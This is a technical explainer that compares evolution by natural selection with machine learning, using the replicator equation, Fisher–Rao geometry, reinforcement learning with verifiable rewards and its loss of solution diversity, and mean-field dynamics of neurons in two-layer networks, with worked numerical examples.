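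Random guessing works here only because of the pretraining. Gan and Isola showed this with small networks that learned to continue curves. When a network had been trained on many types of curve, its perturbed copies continued a straight line in many different ways, some of them correct. Perturbing an untrained network hardly changed its output, and a network trained only on straight lines was already so good that perturbing it brought no improvement. RandOpt also failed on untrained language models and did poorly on small ones. Good models are abundant near large pretrained ones, which may help explain why ES can work with only 30 copies.

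RandOpt has more of a population than ES in one way, because its 50 best models survive and vote on the final answer. But it selects only once, and no new models are made from the survivors. Gan and Isola also used the 50 models' answers to train a single model by ordinary gradient descent. On GSM8K, a model with 1.5 billion weights scored 58.8% before training, 76.4% with 50 voters and 74.9% as a single retrained model. For a model with 3 billion weights, the figures were 79.8%, 87.1% and 84.3%. The single model therefore kept about 90% of the voters' gain at the smaller size and about 60% at the larger size.

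## Is selection on a population itself a kind of gradient ascent?

Evolution strategies ascend a gradient by scoring variants that never reproduce. Natural selection changes the proportions of variants through their reproduction, and under some conditions this change is itself gradient ascent on the population's mean fitness. The ascent is in the space of proportions, which is much larger than the space of genotypes.

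### The replicator equation

Suppose a population contains several types of organism, and each type i grows in number at its own rate f_i. This rate is the type's fitness. The population as a whole grows at the mean rate, f̄, so a type's share p_i rises if its fitness is above the mean and falls if it is below:

rate of change of p_i = p_i × (f_i − f̄)

Biologists call this the replicator equation. Versions of it also appear in policy-gradient methods, where the types are a model's possible answers, and in descriptions of the neurons inside a single network.

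Suppose three types have shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and fitnesses of 1, 2 and 4. The mean fitness is 0.5 + 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.9. The first type's share changes at a rate of 0.5 × (1 − 1.9) = −0.45 per unit of time, the second's at +0.03 and the third's at +0.42.

Mean fitness rises at a rate of (−0.45 × 1) + (0.03 × 2) + (0.42 × 4) = 1.29. This equals the variance in fitness, 0.5 × 0.9² + 0.3 × 0.1² + 0.2 × 2.1². The two are always equal when each type's fitness is constant, which is a version of the geneticist Ronald Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection. If all types are equally fit, the variance is zero and selection has no effect.

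### Why rare types count for more

Gradient ascent moves in the direction that gives the largest gain per unit of distance, so the answer depends on how we measure distance. Ordinary distance treats a rise from 1% to 2% like a rise from 50% to 51%, although the rarer type has doubled. The Fisher–Rao metric, which biologists call the Shahshahani metric, instead divides each squared change by the type's present share:

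squared distance = sum of (change in p_i)² / p_i

To find the steepest direction, let v_i be the change in each share. The gain in mean fitness is the sum of f_i v_i. We want the largest gain for a fixed distance, and the v_i must add up to zero because the shares always add up to 1. The standard method for such problems (Lagrange multipliers) gives f_i − λ = c × v_i / p_i, where λ and c are constants. Therefore

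v_i is proportional to p_i × (f_i − λ)

The changes add up to zero only if λ is the mean fitness f̄, so the steepest direction is the one in the replicator equation. Because the metric divides by the share, the same change counts as a larger distance for a rarer type, and steepest ascent therefore multiplies by the share.

With ordinary distance, the factor p_i disappears and λ becomes the plain average of the three fitnesses, 2.33, which ignores how common each type is:

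| Type | Share | Fitness | Rate under selection | Rate under ordinary steepest ascent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.45 | −1.33 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 2 | +0.03 | −0.33 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 4 | +0.42 | +1.67 |

The second type grows under selection because it is fitter than the average organism. Under ordinary steepest ascent it shrinks, because its fitness is below the unweighted average of the listed fitnesses. The last two columns can be compared for direction but not for overall speed. Per unit of Fisher–Rao distance, mean fitness rises by 1.14 in the selection direction and 1.11 in the ordinary one. Per unit of ordinary distance, it rises by 2.09 and 2.16, respectively.

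The factor p_i also reflects the biological fact that only existing members of a type can produce more of it. If the third type were absent, ordinary steepest ascent would still increase its share, which would require organisms without parents. Under the replicator equation, a type with a share of zero stays at zero, as Harper (2009) points out in *Information Geometry and Evolutionary Game Theory*.

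There is a reason to use the Fisher–Rao metric besides making selection look like gradient ascent. Suppose we label the first type's members with harmless markers, splitting it into three subtypes that all have a fitness of 1. The list of fitnesses is now 1, 1, 1, 2 and 4, with an average of 1.8, so ordinary steepest ascent makes the second type grow instead of shrink, even though only the labels have changed. The Fisher–Rao metric avoids this problem because splitting a type into subtypes in fixed proportions leaves all distances the same. *On the Fisher Metric of Conditional Probability Polytopes* (Montúfar, Rauh and Ay, 2014) recounts that the mathematician Chentsov proved it is the only metric with this property, apart from a constant factor.

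### One point in a larger space

The three shares define a single point inside a triangle. Each corner of the triangle is a population with only one type, and the points in between are mixtures. Selection moves the point along one smooth path. Montúfar and colleagues give its formula when fitnesses are constant:

p_i at time t = p_i at the start × e^(t f_i), divided by the sum of the same expression over all types

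In the example, the second type's share rises until mean fitness reaches 2, at about t = 0.07, and peaks at 30.1%. By t = 1 the three types' shares are about 9%, 15% and 75%, and the third type eventually takes over.

The population therefore follows a single trajectory through the interior, while a walker that holds one genotype at a time can only be at a corner. To follow the population's path, a computer would have to store a share for every type, and a genome with just 30 sites of two states each has over a billion types.

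The landscape is different too. With constant fitnesses, mean fitness is a weighted average of the types' fitnesses, so its graph over the triangle is a tilted plane without local peaks. Even a fitness valley disappears in this space, so if a few organisms already have both of the mutations needed to reach the far side, their share grows. But the replicator equation doesn't explain how those first few arose.

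The population can be described as one point only because the point's coordinates include every variant, so the result doesn't show that one variant could do what the population does.

### When selection stops climbing

So far each type's fitness has been constant. Harper gives a more general condition, that the fitnesses must be the ordinary slopes of some function of the shares. The classic case is a gene with several versions in organisms that carry two copies of it, where pairing version i with version j gives the same fitness as pairing j with i. *Introductory Lectures on Stochastic Population Systems* (Dawson, 2017) shows that selection then follows half the gradient of mean fitness, and mean fitness rises at twice the variance in fitness among the gene's versions.

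Without this kind of symmetry, selection can lower mean fitness. For example, the bacteria that live on another type's waste had an advantage of 10% × (1 − 2x) at a share of x. If the sugar-eaters' fitness is always 1, mean fitness is 1 + 0.1x − 0.2x², which is highest when a quarter of the bacteria eat waste. But the waste-eaters still have an advantage at that point, so their share keeps rising to a half, and mean fitness falls from 1.0125 back to 1.

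Selection still increases a function here, x − x², which is highest at x = 1/2. Such a function always exists when there are two types. When three types beat one another in a circle, as in rock, paper, scissors, the shares can return to their starting values. Any function of the shares would then return to its starting value too, so it can't have increased all the way around the loop.

Mutation and recombination can also cause cycles. According to Dawson, selection with mutation is gradient ascent only if the rate of mutation into each type doesn't depend on the original type. Even then, the function that rises combines mean fitness with a term that drops without limit as any type produced by mutation becomes rare, so the population settles on a mixture. Other patterns of mutation can produce stable cycles. Ethan Akin proved that selection with recombination can cycle even with two genes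 that each have two versions. Sourbut's argument about freely mixing genes avoids this because it assumes infinitesimal mutations that don't affect one another.

Finally, the replicator equation assumes an infinite population, so it leaves out the bad luck that eliminates most new beneficial mutations.

### A bell-shaped population

Tracking billions of shares is impractical, but sometimes a few numbers describe the population well enough. Suppose each organism has a measurable trait, such as height. Adding up the changes in the replicator equation gives

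rate of change of the mean trait = covariance of trait and fitness

The covariance between a trait and fitness is positive if organisms with larger values of the trait tend to be fitter. If the trait follows a bell curve, the covariance equals the trait's variance times the rate at which mean fitness changes as the whole curve shifts. Evolution strategies use the same identity to estimate a slope from random perturbations.

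Otwinowski and LaMont (2019), in *Information-geometric optimization with natural selection*, give the version for many traits:

rate of change of the mean = covariance matrix × gradient of mean fitness

The covariance matrix lists how much each trait varies and how much each pair varies together. Multiplying the fitness gradient by this matrix gives the natural gradient, the direction of steepest ascent when the Fisher–Rao metric measures distance between whole distributions. Moving the mean height by 1 cm is a small change if heights vary widely, but a large one if everyone is nearly the same height. A population therefore moves more easily in directions where it already varies.

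Suppose two traits vary independently, with variances of 0.04 and 0.01, and mean fitness rises with a slope of 2 for the first trait and 4 for the second. The trait means then move at rates of 0.08 and 0.04, so the first trait changes twice as fast although its slope is half as steep. If the traits varied together, selection on one would also move the other.

The same formula nearly holds when selection is strong and mutation is weak. A uniform population has no spread, but Otwinowski and LaMont show that the spread of its possible mutations replaces it in the formula. The expected step per mutation is the covariance matrix of the mutations times the gradient of fitness. If mutations are equally likely in all directions, this is an ordinary gradient step, which agrees with Sourbut's proof.

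Over longer periods, selection also takes account of curvature. Suppose a trait has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and fitness is a parabola with its top at 10, a slope of 5 at the starting point and a curvature of 0.5. Otwinowski and LaMont's formula for the shift in the mean after time t is

shift = slope / (1/(t × starting variance) + curvature)

The mean reaches 3.3 at t = 1 and 8.3 at t = 10, and it approaches 10 as t grows. Dividing the slope by the curvature in this way is Newton's method, which reaches the top of a parabola in one step.

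A real population would not get that far without new variation. Among a million organisms drawn from this bell curve, the highest trait value is typically just under 5, and selection alone can't produce a higher one. Otwinowski and LaMont argue more generally that strong selection leaves so few types with a sizeable share of the population that the bell curve stops being a good description, even if fitness is exactly a parabola.

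Their own algorithm therefore keeps the population's diversity constant by adjusting the strength of selection and recombining members into new ones. They compared it with CMA-ES, a method that stores a mean and a covariance matrix and draws new samples from them. On 24 test functions with five variables, the two performed about equally well overall, once the experimenters had found a good diversity setting for their algorithm. Their algorithm did better on some functions with many peaks but failed completely on one because of its stopping rule. The comparison is imperfect because their algorithm makes new members around the best one found so far instead of around the mean. Still, it suggests that a stored mean and covariance can often replace a lasting population on problems of this size.

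### Two separate clusters

A mean and a covariance matrix are a poor summary if the population has split into separate groups. Suppose half the organisms have a trait value of −1 and half have +1. Fitness is 1 for trait values within 0.2 of −1, 1.2 for those within 0.2 of +1, and 0 for all others. The mean trait is 0 and the variance is 1.

The covariance of trait and fitness is 0.1, so the mean starts moving towards +1 at that rate. In a normally distributed population with the same mean and variance, most members would have a fitness of 0, and the mean would start moving at a rate of only 0.019. A gradient method starting at the mean wouldn't move at all, because fitness is flat there.

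The replicator equation is still correct in this example. The fitter cluster gradually replaces the other one, and the mean passes through values such as 0.5 that no organism has. But a single location and a spread around it don't describe this population. If the clusters were types that each did better when rare, both would persist, and the mean would permanently stay at values that no organism has.

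### Selection as inference

In the dish of bacteria from the first section, type B's 10% advantage raised its share from 10% to 10.9% in one generation. Now suppose a detective thinks there is a 10% chance that the butler did it, and finds a clue that is 1.1 times as likely if the butler is guilty as if he is innocent. By Bayes' theorem, the new probability is 10% × 1.1 / 1.01, which is also 10.9%.

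*The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic* (Harper, 2009) compares the replicator equation to Bayesian inference. The types in a population correspond to hypotheses, their shares to probabilities, and their fitnesses to how well each hypothesis predicts the evidence. Mean fitness corresponds to the overall probability of the evidence, the divisor that makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Ordinary Bayesian inference is the special case in which a type's fitness doesn't depend on the other types' shares.

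This reading also applies to some populations whose mean fitness falls. Harper uses the KL divergence between a stable mixture and the current one to measure how much the population has left to learn. He proves that, near a mixture containing every type, selection always reduces this divergence if and only if the mixture is evolutionarily stable, meaning that it does better against nearby populations than they do against themselves. As the waste-eaters' share rises from 10% to 50%, the divergence falls from 0.51 to zero, including over the stretch where mean fitness declines.

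Harper writes that results such as Fisher's theorem are mathematical facts that "happen to model evolutionary processes rather than facts about natural selection itself". The replicator equation follows from counting organisms that grow at different rates. Calling it inference or gradient ascent doesn't change its predictions or explain why one type is fitter than another, which is usually what a biologist wants to know.

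The comparison can still be useful for transferring methods between fields. *Connections between sequential Bayesian inference and evolutionary dynamics* (Pathiraja and Wacker, 2024) extends it to continuous traits and to filtering, which means tracking something hidden, such as a moving object, from noisy measurements. Mutation corresponds to the step where a filter spreads out its estimates because the object may have moved. In linear problems with bell-shaped noise, fitness that depends on the rest of the population corresponds to a correction that engineers already use to keep filters from becoming overconfident. Pathiraja and Wacker used this second correspondence to find settings that make a filter more accurate when its model of the object's motion is wrong.

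The shared name "gradient ascent" is less helpful for comparing evolution with neural network training, because each step of SGD usually produces a new set of weights, whereas selection alone only changes the proportions of existing types.

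## Is reinforcement learning selection on a population of answers?

A language model's weights determine the probability of every possible answer to a question, so a training step changes those probabilities, much as selection changes the shares of types in a population.

Reinforcement learning (RL) changes these shares directly by making higher-scoring answers more likely. When the score comes from an automatic check, such as comparing the final answer with the known solution, researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

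### One group of four answers

Suppose a model tries to solve the same quadratic equation four times. It gets the right roots twice by factoring and once with the quadratic formula, but makes an arithmetic mistake in the remaining attempt and gets the wrong answer. The checker gives each correct answer 1 and the wrong one 0.

GRPO subtracts the group's average score, 0.75, from each score, which leaves +0.25 for each correct answer and −0.75 for the wrong one. The standard version divides these differences by the standard deviation of the scores, 0.43, to get "advantages" of +0.58 and −1.73. For each answer, backpropagation finds the direction in weight space that raises the log of that answer's probability fastest. GRPO multiplies each direction by the answer's advantage, averages the four results and moves the weights in the resulting direction, with some limits on the size of the change.

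Factoring is reinforced twice and the formula only once, although both methods are correct. If all four answers had been correct, every advantage would have been zero and the group would have had no effect.

The answers in a group vary, and their scores affect later answers, but the model doesn't copy any of them into the next group. It samples four new answers the next time it is given the question. It could also generate the four one at a time, just as a single computer could score the copies in an evolution strategy one at a time. The group is therefore better understood as a sample from a larger population, the model's whole distribution over answers. An answer's share of that population is its probability, and these shares carry over from one step to the next.

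### The extra factor

The comparison with selection is easiest to make exact if each answer has its own adjustable number, called a logit. The softmax function makes each answer's probability proportional to e raised to its logit.

In this table of independent answers, natural gradient ascent on the average reward is exactly the replicator equation, with reward in place of fitness, as *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) notes. Each logit changes at a rate equal to the answer's reward minus the mean reward. Under the plain gradient, which ordinary policy-gradient methods use, Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, show that this rate is also multiplied by the answer's own probability. If r_i is the reward of answer i and r̄ is the mean reward, then

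rate of change of p_i = p_i × [p_i (r_i − r̄) − sum over all j of p_j² (r_j − r̄)]

For the three types from the previous section, now treated as answers, the two rules give these rates:

| Answer | Share | Reward | Replicator equation | Plain softmax gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.45 | −0.159 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 2 | +0.03 | +0.049 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 4 | +0.42 | +0.110 |

The learning rate affects the overall speed but not the proportions. The best answer gains 14 times as much as the second-best under the replicator equation, but only 2.3 times as much under the plain gradient.

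A rare answer has two disadvantages under the plain gradient. The model seldom samples it, so it is seldom reinforced, and each update raises its probability only in proportion to its current probability. The replicator version removes the first disadvantage by dividing each sampled answer's contribution by its probability. Morrill, Bowling and colleagues (2022) point out in *Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics* that this makes the updates noisier.

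Suppose there are only two answers, a correct one with reward 1 and a wrong one with reward 0. If the correct answer starts at 1%, it reaches 50% after 4.6 units of time under the replicator equation and 54 under the plain gradient. If it starts at 0.1%, the times are 6.9 and 506.

This difference matters when conditions change. Hennes and colleagues tested both rules on a coin-matching game in which the opponent plays heads for the first 40% of the rounds and then tails. The plain gradient was slow to switch because by then it rarely played tails. Adding a useless third option slowed it so much that its losses, compared with always playing tails, grew in proportion to the length of the game. The losses of Hedge, a step-by-step version of the replicator equation, stayed nearly constant.

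### Answers that share weights

A real language model has no separate logit for each complete answer. All its answers depend on the same weights, so raising one of them also changes others that the model never sampled. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, give a formula for the size of this effect. Let U_i be the gradient of the log-probability of answer i. If the model trains on answer j with advantage A_j and learning rate η, then

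change in the log-probability of answer i ≈ η × A_j × (U_i · U_j)

For example, suppose a model has two weights, the sampled answer's gradient is (1, 2), the advantage is 1 and the learning rate is 0.01. The sampled answer becomes about 5% more likely. An unsampled answer with gradient (2, 1) becomes about 4% more likely, one with gradient (2, −1) stays equally likely, and one with gradient (−2, −1) becomes about 4% less likely.

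Huang and colleagues measured these products for correct solutions to competition maths problems. Solutions that used the same method usually raised each other's probability, while solutions that used different methods lowered each other's probability or had little effect on it. RL therefore seems to act on methods more than on exact wordings, which helps explain how it can work even though a model almost never writes the same long answer twice.

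In the dish of bacteria, by contrast, the success of one type does not create members of a similar type that was absent. Training on one question can also change the model's answers to others. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) describes "negative interference", in which training on problems a model often solves lowers its chance of solving harder ones. The harder problems then produce fewer correct samples to learn from, so the model can stop solving them altogether. The replicator equation for a single question does not include this interaction between questions.

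### What happens to equally good answers

Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026), in *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, model RL as replicator dynamics over complete solutions and ask what happens to two correct ones. They predict a different result for each of three training methods:

- With STaR, which trains a model on its own correct answers, the more common solution pulls ahead until it takes over.
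- With GRPO, both solutions have the same fitness, so their ratio changes only by chance.
- With DPO, which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, the rarer solution catches up.

In this model, training with GRPO still reduces variety by chance. Because each batch has a finite number of answers, the share of each solution changes randomly, as the share of a gene does in a small population when some individuals happen to reproduce more than others. These changes add up until only a few solutions are left.

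However, the prediction for GRPO depends on the replicator equation, and GRPO normally uses the plain gradient. Suppose a model solves quadratics correctly by factoring 40% of the time and by the formula 20% of the time, and gives the same wrong answer the other 40%. Under the replicator equation, factoring stays twice as common as the formula as the wrong answer disappears. The plain gradient gives factoring larger updates because it is more common. By the time accuracy reaches 99%, the model uses factoring about 88% of the time and the formula about 11%, so variety can disappear even if neither method is lost by chance.

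The reward does not prevent this. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that once all the probability is on correct answers, the usual RLVR objective has the same value however that probability is divided among them.

d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, tested for this loss with five kinds of problem for which a program can tell different correct solutions apart. Their measure is the chance that two correct answers to the same question are different solutions. In the quadratic example, it would fall from 0.44 to 0.20. They trained a 3-billion-weight model with three RL methods on each kind of problem, and variety fell in 14 of the 15 comparisons. Before training, the model solved 73 of 128 Python problems in more than one way, and after one of the methods it did so for as few as 22.

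D'Aliberti and colleagues also tested seven leading commercial and open models. GPT-5.6 Sol solved every graph-colouring problem at one level of difficulty, but eight attempts at a problem produced only 1.16 different colourings on average. RL may be responsible for this lack of variety, but they didn't have versions of these models from before RL to compare.

Huang and colleagues argue that concentrating on one method eventually makes a model's accuracy collapse too, and they observed such collapses late in training with five RL recipes. The collapse can't be immediate, since the models in d'Aliberti and colleagues' experiments lost variety while their accuracy held steady or improved.

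### Success over many attempts

Most research on lost variety uses a different measure, pass@k, which is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. It doesn't count different solutions, so a model that always gives the same correct answer gets a perfect score. Pass@k falls when RL makes some problems practically unsolvable for the model. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of solving each of two problems, and RL changes this to 90% for one and 0% for the other. Average accuracy on a single attempt rises from 5% to 45%, but with 100 attempts, the original model almost always solves both problems and the trained model solves only one.

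Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that RL models did better on one attempt in maths, programming and visual reasoning, but the base models they started from overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On one maths benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead of its RL version at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to 25 school maths problems that it rarely got right, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them.

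Increasing the number of sampled answers per question from 8 to 32 helped only slightly. Making the RL model's output more random also did not close the gap.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) argues that a drop in overall pass@k doesn't show that a model learned nothing new, because losses on some problems can hide gains on others. If a model has a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it already solves it at least once in 256 attempts 99.4% of the time. Further training on that problem can hardly raise pass@256, but it can still make the model worse at others.

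*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 released RL models with the models they started from, all of which already wrote long chains of reasoning. It measured how much accuracy RL gained on problems that the original model got wrong in all eight attempts. After subtracting the problems that only the original model solved, this gain was at most 2.1 points on any of four test sets. Most of the improvement came from finishing within the length limit or from being right more reliably. Of 144 physics problems that only the RL model solved, just 3.5% held up when Yang resampled them or read the solutions. Eight attempts are too few to show that the original model could not solve a problem, so this test should have overstated how many problems RL made solvable.

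The gain in accuracy doesn't seem to require the loss of variety. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) generated solutions to 120 competition problems with a base model, but substituted the RL model's top-ranked token wherever the two models' top-ranked tokens differed. This changed only about 4% of tokens but recovered 90.5% of the RL model's gain on one attempt. With 256 attempts, the combination solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the RL model. The method requires running both models at every step, so it is useful mainly for diagnosis.

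### Giving rare answers an advantage

To counter the loss of variety, Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar add a diversity term to the objective. One part of this term, entropy, gives an answer with probability p a bonus proportional to −log p, so rarer answers get a larger bonus. This resembles the way two types of bacteria can coexist because each has an advantage when it is rare.

The bonus also goes to wrong answers. If ε is its strength and correct answers have a reward of 1, each wrong answer ends up with about e^(−1/ε) times the probability of a correct one. At ε = 0.1, a thousand wrong answers together have 4.5% of the probability of one correct answer. At ε = 0.2, they have 6.7 times its probability. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar therefore add a second part that penalises similarity among correct answers only. They prove that the full objective leads to a single stable mixture, but the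 proof treats answers as independent entries in a table. The second part also needs a reliable way to judge which solutions are similar.

d'Aliberti and colleagues instead save one example of each correct solution the model finds and keep training on all the saved examples equally. A rare solution then gets as much practice as a common one. On a model with half a billion weights, their main version solved 90% more problems within eight attempts than a standard RL method did, with 1.9 times the effective number of solutions. When they practised solutions in proportion to how often the model had found them, variety was lower but overall accuracy was about the same. The equal weighting therefore protects variety, but the method can't save a solution that the model never samples.

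### Does a pretrained model have standing variation?

A pretrained model's spread of answers exists before RL starts to reward some of them, so it counts as standing variation in a population of answers. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school maths problems for which a model's most probable answer was wrong before RL and right afterwards. The original model solved all 29 within 64 attempts, so RL had correct answers to select from. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that RL can also match different problems to different strategies from the pretraining data, so selection need not favour the same strategy for every problem.

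One set of weights produces all this variation, much as a single genotype could if its carriers developed at random into different types. The variation therefore does not require a population of models.

A language model gives practically every answer some probability, so comparing RL to selection on a population requires a cutoff for which answers count as present. With eight samples per question, a correct method with a probability of 1% appears in about 8% of groups, while one with a probability of one in a million appears in about one of every 125,000 groups. RL can use the first method, but the second is effectively absent unless training on similar answers makes it more common.

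New variants can also come from outside the model, like migrants joining a population. Yue and colleagues found that training on a stronger model's solutions raised success at every number of attempts they tested. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports gains with both one attempt and 256. In its method, a teacher model first gives guidance on problems near or beyond the base model's limit, and RL then reinforces what the guidance introduced.

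d'Aliberti and colleagues tested whether the variety that remains after RL is useful when conditions change. They collected eight answers from each model, then removed an option from the task, such as an ingredient in a meal-planning problem or a colour in a graph-colouring one. Models trained with saved solutions were more likely than those trained with ordinary RL to have already given an answer that still worked.

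## Is one neural network already a population of parts?

A single set of weights can produce a population of answers. A wide network is also a population in a more literal sense, because it has thousands of neurons that start out different and change at the same time. Mathematicians have worked out how the distribution of these neurons changes during training, at least for networks with one layer of neurons between the input and the output.

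### Neurons that share an error

Researchers call this a two-layer network, since it has a layer of weights on each side of the neurons. Mei, Montanari and Nguyen (2018), in *A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layer Neural Networks*, write its output as an average over N neurons:

network's output = (1/N) × sum of σ(x; θ_i)

Here x is the input, θ_i is the list of neuron i's weights, and σ(x; θ_i) is that neuron's contribution. The order of the neurons makes no difference, so the loss depends only on how the neurons are distributed over the possible values of θ.

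If the loss is the average squared error, multiplying out the square gives one term for each neuron and one for each pair. The single terms are lower for neurons that agree with the correct answer, and the pair terms are higher for neurons that duplicate one another. Apart from a constant factor, the terms that involve a particular neuron add up to its potential, Ψ:

Ψ(θ) = average over the data of (network's output − correct answer) × σ(x; θ)

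A neuron has a low potential if it is active where the network's output is too low.

Suppose a network that judges pictures has two kinds of neuron, one responding to edges and one to colours. The two kinds of output are unrelated and each has an average square of 1. The correct answer is 0.6 times the edge output plus 0.4 times the colour output. If a share p of the neurons are edge neurons, their potential is p − 0.6, and the colour neurons' potential is 0.6 − p. With 10% edge neurons, the network has too few edge neurons, and the potentials are −0.5 for edge neurons and +0.5 for colour neurons. At 60%, both potentials and the error are zero.

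Edge neurons are therefore worth more when they are rare, like the bacteria that live on another type's waste.

### Neurons move but do not multiply

SGD changes each neuron by

change in θ_i = 2 × step size × (correct answer − network's output) × gradient of σ(x; θ_i)

The error in this formula is the same for every neuron, and only the last factor differs. On average, each neuron moves down the slope of its own potential, and the neurons' combined movements change the potential for the next step.

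With more and more neurons and smaller and smaller steps, a smooth density ρ can replace the list of neurons. This is the mean-field limit, in which

rate of change of ρ = 2ξ × divergence of (ρ × gradient of Ψ)

where ξ sets the step size at that point in training. The right-hand side is the density of neurons arriving near a given θ minus the density leaving.

Mathematicians call this process a Wasserstein gradient flow. It is steepest descent on the loss when the distance between two distributions of neurons is measured by the Wasserstein distance. To calculate this distance, we move neurons to turn one distribution into the other in the way that minimizes the average squared movement, then take the square root of that average. Moving 1% of the neurons by 3 units gives a distance of 0.3, and moving them by 30 units gives 3. The Fisher–Rao metric, under which selection is gradient ascent,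 depends only on how common the types are, so these two changes would be the same size under it. *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (Peyré, 2025) lists descriptions of learning algorithms among the uses of optimal transport, the theory behind the Wasserstein distance.

This flow never creates or destroys a neuron. In the formula used in *A Dynamical Central Limit Theorem for Shallow Neural Networks* (Chen, Rotskoff and colleagues, 2022), the neurons at any later time are the original ones, each moved along its own path. Every neuron therefore has exactly one successor, however high or low its potential. The neurons vary, and each inherits most of its properties from its earlier self, but there is no differential reproduction.

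Neurons in a network don't reproduce, and this can affect the final result. Suppose that no downhill path leads from a colour neuron to an edge neuron, and that neurons can't change the size of their outputs. A network that starts with 10% edge neurons then keeps 10%, and its squared error stays at 0.5 even though a different mixture would reduce it to zero. Mei and colleagues point out that, in general, if the neurons occupy two separate regions, neither region can gain neurons from the other. Bacteria in the same position would change their proportions by reproducing.

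### What the convergence theorems guarantee

The loss is convex in the density ρ. The loss of a blend of two distributions is at most the weighted average of their losses, so there are no poor local minima. But blending can require neurons to disappear in one place and appear in another, which gradient flow can't do, so Mei and colleagues warn that convexity alone doesn't guarantee success.

Their first general theorem bounds the gap between a real network and the mean-field equation. It assumes that training uses each example only once, that the initial neurons are independent random draws, and that the neurons' outputs are bounded and change smoothly with their weights. The gap is small if the network has many more neurons than each neuron has weights and the training steps are small enough. Using four times as many neurons and a quarter of the step size halves the bound. However, the bound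 grows exponentially with training time, so it is useful only when the network learns quickly.

Chen and colleagues describe long training better. They proved that at every finite time, the deviation from the mean-field path shrinks in proportion to 1/√m as the number of neurons m grows. Deviations of this size eventually vanish if the mean-field network comes to fit the training data perfectly. The proof assumes smooth neurons, which excludes the popular ReLU neuron, whose output is zero for negative inputs and rises linearly for positive ones.

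The mean-field path doesn't necessarily end at a good network. Mei and colleagues studied a task with two classes of points scattered around the same centre, one more widely than the other, so no straight boundary separates them. They proved that SGD gets close to the best possible loss if the neurons' output rises steadily with their input and the data has enough dimensions. The number of examples SGD needs is proportional to the number of dimensions and doesn't depend on the number of neurons.

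They then replaced the neurons with ones whose output first dips and then rises. Two networks of 800 neurons, which differed only in how widely their initial weights were spread, reached very different losses. The mean-field equation predicted both outcomes, including the failure.

Training can recover if every neuron gets a small random push at each step, because some neurons then eventually cross any gap. Mei and colleagues proved that with these random pushes and a pull on the weights towards zero, a wide enough network comes close to the lowest value of the loss plus a penalty on large weights. The time this takes doesn't depend on the number of neurons, but it can grow exponentially with the number of weights in each neuron.

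Without noise, the guarantees depend on how varied the initial neurons are. The main result comes from Lénaïc Chizat and Francis Bach. E, Ma and colleagues (2020) state a version of it in *Towards a Mathematical Understanding of Neural Network-Based Machine Learning*. When the initial neurons cover every direction in the space of weights, the loss falls to its lowest possible value if and only if the potential converges to a single limit. This coverage keeps the neurons from getting stuck, because some already point in any direction that would reduce the loss.

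*On the Convergence of Gradient Descent Training for Two-Layer ReLU-Networks* (Wojtowytsch, 2020) extended the theorem to ReLU neurons. The extension requires data that don't cluster around lower-dimensional planes, and a technical condition that holds for two inputs but may fail for eight or more. Neither version shows that the potential settles.

No real network can cover every direction. In a network of a million neurons with 1,000 input weights each, the neuron closest to any given direction typically starts about 81 degrees away. It can turn during training, but the theorem no longer guarantees that it will turn the right way. Convergence can also be extremely slow. E and colleagues describe fairly smooth functions of d inputs for which the loss after time t has no better bound than about t^(−4/(d−2)). With 42 inputs, that is t^(−0.1), and at that rate, cutting the loss tenfold takes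 10 billion times as much training time.

### Letting neurons reproduce

In *Global convergence of neuron birth-death dynamics*, Rotskoff, Jelassi and colleagues (2019) added the missing births and deaths. Neurons still move down their potentials, but they also multiply if their potential is below average and die off if it is above average:

rate of change of ρ = divergence of (ρ × gradient of Ψ) − α × ρ × (Ψ − Ψ̄)

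Ψ̄ is the mean potential, and α sets the rate of births and deaths. The second term is the replicator equation with −αΨ as the fitness.

Births and deaths make the loss fall faster. If the loss is half the squared error, it falls at a rate of

average squared slope of Ψ + α × variance of Ψ

The variance term has the same form as Fisher's theorem. In the picture example with 10% edge neurons and α = 1, the variance is 0.09, so the loss falls even if no neuron can move.

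To apply this to a finite network, Rotskoff and colleagues' algorithm repeats four operations:

1. Move every neuron by a step of gradient descent.
2. Compare each neuron's potential with the mean.
3. If the potential is higher by an amount D, delete the neuron with probability 1 − e^(−αDΔt), where Δt is the length of the step. If it is lower by D, duplicate the neuron with the same probability.
4. Delete or duplicate randomly chosen neurons until the network has its original number.

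Suppose the picture network has 1,000 neurons, of which 100 respond to edges, and αΔt is 0.1. The mean potential is 0.4, so the edge neurons are 0.9 below it and the colour neurons 0.1 above it. Each edge neuron has an 8.6% chance of being duplicated and each colour neuron a 1% chance of being deleted, so about nine neurons are duplicated and nine deleted. After about 40 steps, half the neurons respond to edges, and the share then approaches 60%. Both kinds persist because each has an advantage when it is too rare.

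Rotskoff and colleagues proved that if the initial neurons cover every possible θ and the distribution settles to a limit, then that limit has the lowest possible loss. Late in training, the excess loss shrinks at least as fast as 1/t. They couldn't prove that the distribution always settles.

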